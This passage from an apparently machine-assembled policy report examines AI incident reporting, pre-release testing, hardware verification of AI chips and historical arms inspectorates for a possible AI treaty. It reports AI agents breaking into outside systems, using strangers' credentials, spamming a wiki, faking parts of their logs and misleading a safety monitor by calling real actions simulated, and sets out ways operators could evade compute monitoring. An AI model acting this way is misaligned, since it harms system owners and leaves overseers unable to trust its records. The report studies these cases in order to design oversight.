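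Of the four rules, the duty to report and correct would have had the best chance of preventing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would have had to report the use of strangers' credentials as soon as it found out, and to satisfy someone outside the company before restarting its tests on 7 July. An outsider might still have missed the danger, since OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about and its own incident leaders had not understood what the message board meant. But this rule also requires the least of governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. A sensible treaty would start with it and require a safety argument for the riskiest internal tests.

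### What the records leave out

These cases don't show how often AI systems cause harm, because that requires knowing how many times the systems were used. Anthropic gives a total, which is rare, but the resulting rate depends heavily on what is counted. The three incidents in its first search involved six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found seven bad runs in all, or one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts came from work without internet access. Neither rate, nor the 82% from Anthropic's simulation, is the chance that Claude will break into a system during ordinary office work.

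Companies also choose what to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately went against their users' wishes. Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post three. Because these counts depend on what each company discloses, they cannot show whether Claude misbehaves more often than OpenAI's models. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

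OpenAI says its incident reports are not comprehensive and don't measure frequency, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company prioritizes new mechanisms and findings that challenge assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). That policy is reasonable for researchers, who learn most from surprises, but regulators also need to know how often known faults recur.

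Outsiders have found cases that OpenAI did not disclose. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers published evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, explaining that the activity did not amount to a security incident. Days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further discoveries.

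Most of the serious cases come from tests in which developers had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This is good evidence that ordinary use is safer per session, but ordinary use could still cause more incidents in total. If the risk per session is 100 times lower but there are 10,000 times as many sessions, there will be 100 times as many incidents. A treaty should also count harm to outsiders from tests, because the owner of a damaged server has the same loss whether a test or ordinary use caused it.

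The records may also be incomplete or false. METR found that agents had faked part of the log in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small and obvious trials. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes any important removals, but the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response from the investigation. Anthropic has since promised METR wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents.

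### Why tests before release give limited assurance

Anthropic tests its models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, but admits that these tests gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that of Mythos 5. Testers measure the harms they have thought of, and Anthropic's testers had not thought of this one. They had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

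Even a harm that testers look for may be too rare to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions. A tester who runs 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of seeing nothing, but a company that handles ten million daily sessions would cause the harm about 100 times a day.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use, which is a problem for shutdown tests too. The Claude models in Anthropic's hacking simulation instead behaved worse, taking severely harmful actions only when their written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Since the situation was fake, the result leaves open what they would do if they believed it was real. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model had concluded that the real internet was fake.

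Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release shows that passing safety tests can be weak evidence that a model should be released. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded giving up. The version without this training did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers that a mistake. An inspector with the same test results would probably have approved it too, even after proving that the tested model was the one on sale.

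Developers reply that they can improve the tests and do not depend on them alone. Anthropic has added impossible tasks to its tests and is preparing longer tests and tests with several agents. It also runs monitors that stop a training or test run when a model probes the limits of its environment. Monitors also have weaknesses. One that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

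Independent testers have moved towards checking the whole system around a model. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder. Such work is a better use of testers than asking them to certify a model as safe. Tests remain useful for confirming that a developer has fixed a known fault, and testers can use incident records to decide which faults to look for.

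### Warning other countries

American states have begun to require incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach on 10 September. If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, the report would have been due by 26 August under California's deadline or by 14 August under New York's.

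It probably would not have met California's definition, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Any report would have gone to California officials, who have no duty under the law to tell Australia. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice.

The nuclear industry has had an international duty of this kind since 1986. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April that year, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government announced the accident. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and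 keep this information up to date. Each party has a contact point that is always available. The convention does not provide for inspections or fines.

An AI version could borrow most of this, but it would need firmer deadlines and a duty to look for incidents. Radiation sets off detectors in other countries, but an intruder in a computer may go unnoticed.

| Step | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
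| Developer tells its government | 24 hours after finding good evidence of unauthorised entry | Time, target, model, whether the activity continues |
| Government tells the affected state | 6 hours later | The same, and the name of someone who can answer questions |
| Developer files a full report | 30 days | Cause, damage, repairs, number of runs searched |
| Developer corrects the report | Whenever the evidence changes | What was wrong and why |

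These deadlines suit incidents that are over. If an agent were still spreading, developers would have to give the much faster warning that a shutdown treaty needs. They would also have to search the records of every agent that could reach the internet, perhaps monthly, and report how many runs they had searched even if they found nothing. Over time, these reports would give the agency the run counts needed to calculate how often incidents occur, which are missing today.

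Only a confirmed entry should be the trigger. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and ended with four incidents, and no government could read 9.2 million warnings. Near misses could go into a separate, less urgent register. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in a public monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already makes a similar distinction between a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident, in which harm has occurred.

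Companies will search less carefully if every discovery brings a lawsuit. METR acknowledges that while writing its report it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in. The treaty could therefore set low penalties for incidents that companies report on time and high penalties for concealment, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. But concealment is hard to prove, so the agency would need the power to examine a sample of a company's records itself.

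Governments would be least willing to report what their own military AI systems had done. The nuclear convention lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI convention would probably need a similar exception, with military incidents between the United States and China going through a separate channel.

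## Engineering studies: verifying how AI chips are used

A government that carried out a forbidden training run would be unlikely to include it in the records it gave to inspectors. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, and most engineers who have studied the problem look for it in and around the chips. Baker and colleagues offer the fullest plan, based on published research and interviews with 18 experts. Much of the equipment it needs does not exist yet. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that a determined cheat could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

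### What inspectors would have to check

Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks, two on declared use (computing that a party has reported) and two on undeclared use.

| Inspectors check that... | A cheat might... |
|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Report a harmless job in place of the real one |
| Declared work obeys the rules | Report a banned job and hope nobody notices |
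| Known data centres do nothing else | Run a secret job beside the declared ones |
| No large groups of unknown chips exist | Build a hidden data centre or scatter chips over many sites |

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a breach inside known data centres but only a 20% chance of finding hidden chips, the treaty's detection rate would be about 20%. Cheats could also combine small breaches, such as using a little spare capacity in known data centres and a few hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each check at, say, half the overall limit.

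### Security features inside the chips

AI chips could be set up to record how they are used. Secure boot, already common in modern chips, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log which model, code and data each job used, and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors who trusted the key would know from the log what the chip had done, with less guesswork than any outside measurement would require.

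A stronger version would make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly received a digital licence. This would also disable chips in hidden data centres. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting the chips' owner issue the licences while inspectors watch.

Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false records, and chipmakers did not design current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it, according to MIRI. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel later counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million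 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American inspectors would also have to trust reports from Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust reports from Nvidia's.

### Network taps

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Inspectors could tap that traffic and compare it with what the declared job should produce. To see everything, they would have to tap every link between chips. Those links are often built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware. Taps between servers or racks are easier to install but miss much of the traffic. With either kind of tap, inspectors could not read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the keys.

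*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it exchanges data with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

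Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid redesigning the chips by moving the tap to the edge of the data centre. Their device would sit on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world. It would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passed, and send inspectors only the hashes. The operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would probably expose at least one:

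$$1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 96\%$$

The device would also overwrite unused fields in the data packets and change their timing, since an operator could hide messages in both. Optical splitters would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

A network tap at the building's edge can't stop a secret job from running inside. It makes the results hard to send out over the network, but guards would still have to stop people from carrying out drives. An operator might also send out a secretly trained model's answers disguised as those of a declared model, so inspectors would have to re-run some of the declared work. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, not a working device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which even a small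 government could afford.

### Accounting for the computing

Inspectors could instead measure the chips from outside and check whether the declared work explains all of the chips' activity. They would first need to know that the declared work was real.

An inspector could randomly choose two neighbouring checkpoints from a declared training run, repeat the training between them and see whether the result matched the later one. The inspector would do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that the inspectors supply and operate while the model's owner controls what information leaves the building.

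A dishonest operator might submit code that loads stored answers instead of computing them, or splice together parts of different training runs. Random sampling would usually miss a splice because it leaves only a few joins, so inspectors would also need to run tests that take little compute on every stretch of training, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights. They could also require the operator to use starting weights and a data order that they can confirm are random, which makes a false history much harder to prepare. But a fixed random order is impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model produces its training data as it goes. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

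Once inspectors trust the declared operations, they can convert them into chip-hours:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Take a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents that runs for 90 days. Electricity meters confirm that the chips were active throughout, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares 3.24 × 10^25 FLOP of work. An H100-equivalent can do 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at its peak, and the inspectors assume 50% utilisation:

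$$\frac{3.24 \times 10^{25}}{3.6 \times 10^{18} \times 0.5} = 18\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

The remaining 3.6 million chip-hours are enough for a secret run of about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. But an honest operator who reached only 42% utilisation would leave the same gap. If the inspectors assumed 42% to avoid a false accusation, the gap would disappear, and a cheat who achieved 50% could hide the whole secret run. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to hide this way, because the cheat would need 16 such data centres.

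The result therefore depends on how well inspectors can estimate the best achievable utilisation, which varies greatly between jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling each job in detail and giving inefficient operators technical help, perhaps for a fee. Inspectors would also have to check whether operators inflate their declarations by reporting the same job twice or padding their code with useless calculations. Non-AI work, such as weather simulation, needs its own checks. An operator could move it to ordinary processors that the treaty doesn't cover.

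### What power meters can detect

In 2026 researchers began to test outside sensors against operators who try to fool them. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much secret work an operator could hide behind a power reading that seems to match the declared work. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the operation that used the most energy in their measurements used about 25 times as much as the one that used the least. An operator can therefore do the declared work in a low-energy way, let inspectors assume it needed more energy, and use the difference for secret work.

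They carried out this attack. With declared work filling about a fifth of a chip's capacity, they added secret work worth another 41% of capacity, and the chip used no more energy than an honest run could have used. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out secret work worth 116% of the chip's capacity, even if inspectors knew the number format of the declared work:

$$0.42 \times \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} + 0.26 \approx 1.16$$

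Here 0.42 is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a secret one can use as little as 0.51. The last term is the amount of secret work that could go undetected because the chip's background power is uncertain. The total can exceed 100% because the secret work can use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster.

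The bound falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and can assume that the secret job resembles a real language model. Inspectors do not yet have a deployable method for finding the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues found that re-running the work adds almost nothing without it. They derived the bound for single chips. If 5.9% also held across 100,000 H100-equivalents, a cheat could hide 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is 46 times the MIRI limit but less than half of 10^26.

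Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing, then used five-second recordings to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out because the chip regularly stops its heavy calculations to update the weights.

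They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. A detector given examples of only the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. The fourth disguise mixed ordinary use with brief updates to a small set of added weights, and the detector caught only 48% to 88% of that training, depending on the model. Adding a rule that flags the short dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp report that an earlier detector, which relied on readings from the chip's own software, caught only 43% of the training under the hardest disguise. An operator could also falsify those readings.

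Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a monitor that flagged anything that differed from recordings of permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in the ordinary use of a model, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once.

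The weak point is the recordings of permitted work. An operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording can make training look normal to the monitor. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 contaminated samples to 340 clean ones completely hid the best-disguised job. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later run known training jobs to confirm that the alarm still worked. Those jobs would have to be disguised, because the faulty monitor still caught undisguised training. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters.

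Inspectors might be able to detect AI training from a data centre's total power use, without a probe on every chip. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then pause to share results about once a second, so the whole site's power use pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. With two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise, which greatly varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. Other machinery with a similar pulse could cause false alarms, and the study had no measurements from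 a real data centre.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, without seeing the model's weights, which no developer would hand over. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other.

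The developer would load the encrypted weights and the model's code into this environment. The chip would compute a fingerprint of both, run the inspectors' tests, and sign a report containing the fingerprint and the results. Servers running the model for customers would later produce signed fingerprints of the model they had loaded, and inspectors would check that these matched the one in the report. This process would hide the weights from the inspectors and the test questions from the developer. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests of this general kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

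The method has the same weakness as other security features in chips, because someone with a stolen key can sign a false fingerprint. It also has to cover every server, or the developer could run a different model on the unchecked ones. The fingerprint must include the surrounding software, since removing a filter can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Each update would produce a new fingerprint, so the treaty would have to specify which updates need a new test.

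Inspectors could also check the model without trusting the developer's chips. They would pick some of the answers customers had received, rerun the same questions on the registered model in a trusted cluster and compare the results. A tap like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose would stop the developer from changing the records after learning which answers the inspectors had picked. Baker and colleagues think developers could cheaply control the small differences between honest chips' answers. To protect customers' privacy, the cluster would report only whether the answers matched.

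A match proves that the inspectors tested the right model, but it doesn't improve the tests. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### How many chips must a cheat hide?

All these methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. A cheat might prefer to use hidden ones. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP needs

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 320\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

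and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000. The table allows 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 320 | 32,000 |
| Power | About half a megawatt, as much as 370 American homes | About 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 homes |
| Satellite images | Very little chance; the chips fit in one large room | Good chance, unless the site is underground or disguised |
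| Electricity records | Little chance; many factories use more | Good chance, unless the site generates its own power or has a convincing cover |
| Chip sales records | Little chance; a few dozen servers are easy to lose | Useful for new purchases, but not for smuggled chips |

A cheater willing to take a full year could use fewer chips, about 80 for the smaller run and about 7,900 for the larger one, and a quarter of the power.

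Satellites and electricity records would therefore be of some use in detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP, but almost no use for one of 10^24. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a state could put a data centre underwater or in a building that looks like something else. Infrared images may show waste heat, but half a megawatt would look ordinary in any industrial district.

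Sales records have already failed to track large numbers of AI chips. If Epoch AI's lowest estimate is right, smugglers brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for nine secret runs of 10^26 FLOP or 900 of 10^24. Those chips would be missing from the records when a treaty took effect.

A register of individual chips would be stronger. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If a country had secretly moved 320 of its million registered chips, inspectors would need to check about 9,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it had moved 32,000, they would need to check fewer than 100. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to fake, so that the owner could not show inspectors the same chip twice. Inspectors would also have to arrive before the owner could bring the missing chips back.

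Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start at once by visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Future chips could report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The delays would show roughly where a chip was, as long as nobody had stolen its key.

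The register's main gap is chips that owners never declared. A treaty could narrow this gap with an amnesty of a few months, during which owners could register smuggled chips without punishment, but a government planning to cheat would not use it.

### Training across many sites

A cheat could also split a large training run across small sites. If 32,000 chips were spread evenly over 100 sites, each site would have 320 chips and be as hard to find as the smaller run in the table. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of about 5,000 chips training a model together, and warn that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

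Scattering chips across many sites makes cheating harder in some ways, since every site needs a building, staff and a network connection. If each of 100 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. That site might hold only a few hundred undeclared chips, and inspectors would have to work out what the chips were part of by tracing the site's network traffic and suppliers before the other sites shut down.

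For known sites, Scher and Thiergart favour a limit on data transfer. Groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but send very little outside. A cap of 10 megabits a second would let a group send out about 300,000 tokens of text a second. Sharing one full set of 16-bit updates for a model with 100 billion parameters would take

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 160{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 44\ \text{hours}$$

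The groups could share updates only 48 times in 90 days, whereas chips in an ordinary large training run share them about once a second. But if a cheating operator compressed the updates a hundredfold, each exchange would take 27 minutes and the groups could make almost 5,000 of them, which might be enough to train a useful model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that public chatbot services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so honest operators would have to add it outside the capped link.

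MIRI suggests developing chips that can run models but cannot train them. Some companies already sell chips specialised for running models, but a determined state might be able to train models on them, so designers would have to block training deliberately.

Consumer hardware is another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. MIRI considers most of them too weak to need monitoring for now. Baker and colleagues expect that if training across thousands of home computers became practical, methods based on AI chips would fail and inspectors would have to rely on people who knew about the project.

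### Combining the layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each covering all four checks. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and outside sensors combined with re-running. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Even weak layers add up if they fail independently. If each catches 30% of breaches, together they catch

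$$1 - 0.7^{6} \approx 88\%$$

That is more than the 80% needed to deter a state that would gain four times as much from cheating as it would lose if caught. But the layers may share weaknesses. Suppose half of all cheats know a way to defeat all six, and each layer independently catches 60% of the others. Each layer would still catch 30% of breaches on average, but all six together would catch only

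$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^{6}) \approx 50\%$$

In the worst case, every layer misses the same breaches, and six are no better than one.

Some of these verification methods share weaknesses. Network taps and outside sensors both depend on seals, cameras and trusted clusters, so a saboteur who corrupted one cluster might defeat both. A small, loyal team under close surveillance could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. Taps and sensors would also miss any chips left off the chip register, because nobody would have installed them there.

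The layers can also strengthen one another. A state would need specialists to break a chip's security or tamper with a sensor, and any of them might reveal the cheating. Baker and colleagues think this would make secret cheating harder, though AI could reduce the number of people involved by automating more of the work. An agency could reduce the weaknesses that the layers share by buying its taps and sensors from different suppliers and assigning them to separate teams. It could also pay attackers to try to defeat all the layers at once, because testing one layer at a time would not reveal a weakness that several share.

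Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects, then having world-class experts attack the devices, and only then mass-producing them. Full coverage might take one sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices. Research funding has been small, with the main grants they list for network-tap devices in 2024 totaling $4.1 million, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

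## Historical comparisons: the case for an inspection agency

Someone would have to install the sensors on AI chips, keep the register and decide how to respond to an alarm. States have created inspectorates for other dangerous technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies a total ban on chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty without an international agency.

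### Three inspectorates at work

| | IAEA | OPCW | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Audits nuclear material; its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council | Checks declarations, investigates alleged attacks, inspects suspected sites on request | Each side checked the other's bases and one missile factory |
| Staff | International civil servants | About 100 international inspectors | Officials of the two governments |
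| Access | Declared sites, and more where a state has agreed | Declared military and industrial sites; in principle, any site | Listed sites and factory gates |
| Record | Missed Iraq's programme before 1991, judged Iraq correctly in 2003 | Verified the destruction of all declared stocks, but Syria hid some of its weapons | 2,692 missiles destroyed by 1991; treaty ended in 2019 |

The IAEA compares a government's reports with inspectors' findings and other information, such as news, trade data and tips from other states. Krawec (2026) argues in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the system works because of this cross-checking. It takes a lot of labour, with inspectors spending more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in one year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

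OPCW members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025) and had destroyed all of them under inspection by 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows the OPCW to carry out challenge inspections. The accusing state sends its request to the executive council and the director-general at the same time, and the council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

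Challenge inspections are a strong power on paper, but no member appears to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria. The OPCW's council later found that Syria had not declared all its weapons, HSToday reported. Inspectors got wide access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. According to the OPCW (2026), they have since visited 20 locations and received more than 50,000 pages of documents. At least two of the locations may be sites that Syria should have declared, the OPCW says.

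Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The inspections had ended more than a decade before the accusation, so the treaty's collapse is weak evidence about whether mutual inspection works.

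### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so it defines how much matters and how soon inspectors should notice a loss. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a state might make one bomb from, allowing for waste. The IAEA's glossary puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

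| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Detection time should roughly match conversion time, though inspectors may allow longer in a state where they have found no sign of hidden activities, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran. A month is too slow for uranium in metal form.

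The agency has missed these goals in Iran, where it lacks access. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In November 2026, seventeen months after the bombing and against a goal of one month, the agency still could not say where the uranium was, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

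An AI agency could set goals in the same way. Let the significant quantity be 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. The conversion time for a site with *N* H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation is then

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{N \times 10^{15} \times 0.4}\ \text{seconds}$$

| Chips at the site | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 320 | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
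| 1.1 million | 38 minutes |

Monthly visits would be frequent enough for a site with fewer than about 1,000 chips, but larger sites would need continuous monitoring. The agency would also have to keep lowering its significant quantity as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of plutonium required for a bomb will be about the same in 2036 as it is now.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the reform it led to

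Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections. During the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme that cost $10–15 billion and employed about 20,000 people, according to The Washington Institute. IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year, but saw only the declared facilities, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the press had speculated about secret work for years, but there was no hard information.

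After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers. At one site, which Iraq said made transformers, the first team noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which were magnets for enriching uranium. Guards refused to let inspectors into the camp where the equipment had been taken, and when the inspectors got in three days later, it was gone. The team tracked it to another camp and arrived without warning. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Within days Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to almost 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

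Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the failure in *Timeline Iraq* on a rule that inspectors verify only what a state declares. The agency's reform programme led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports more about its nuclear industry and gives inspectors wider access. Baute thinks this authority would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. It might not have revealed everything, because the IAEA confirmed in 1995 that Iraq had run its centrifuge programme in a Baghdad suburb, not at Tuwaitha as it had claimed.

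States had to accept the protocol one by one, and many took years. According to the EU (2026), the IAEA has concluded that 75 states use all their nuclear material peacefully. Another 63 have accepted the protocol but still await that conclusion. An AI treaty that began with inspections of declared data centres and left wider access for later would repeat the mistake, and it might take a scandal to correct it.

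The stronger inspections in Iraq gave the Security Council a correct answer. By March 2003 inspectors had made 247 visits to 147 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American search after the invasion confirmed this. But the inspections didn't stop the United States, which had already decided to invade.

### What past treaties chose

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), produced at a short research event in April 2026, used Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements to count 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In treaties among more than two states, the parties ran 53% of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaties ran 26%, and existing organisations ran 21%.

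The pattern arises because mutual inspection requires many more arrangements as more states join. Two states need one, but fifty would need 1,225. A shared agency needs only fifty, one with each state. An accused state also finds it harder to dismiss an agency's findings as a rival's propaganda. Institutions ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

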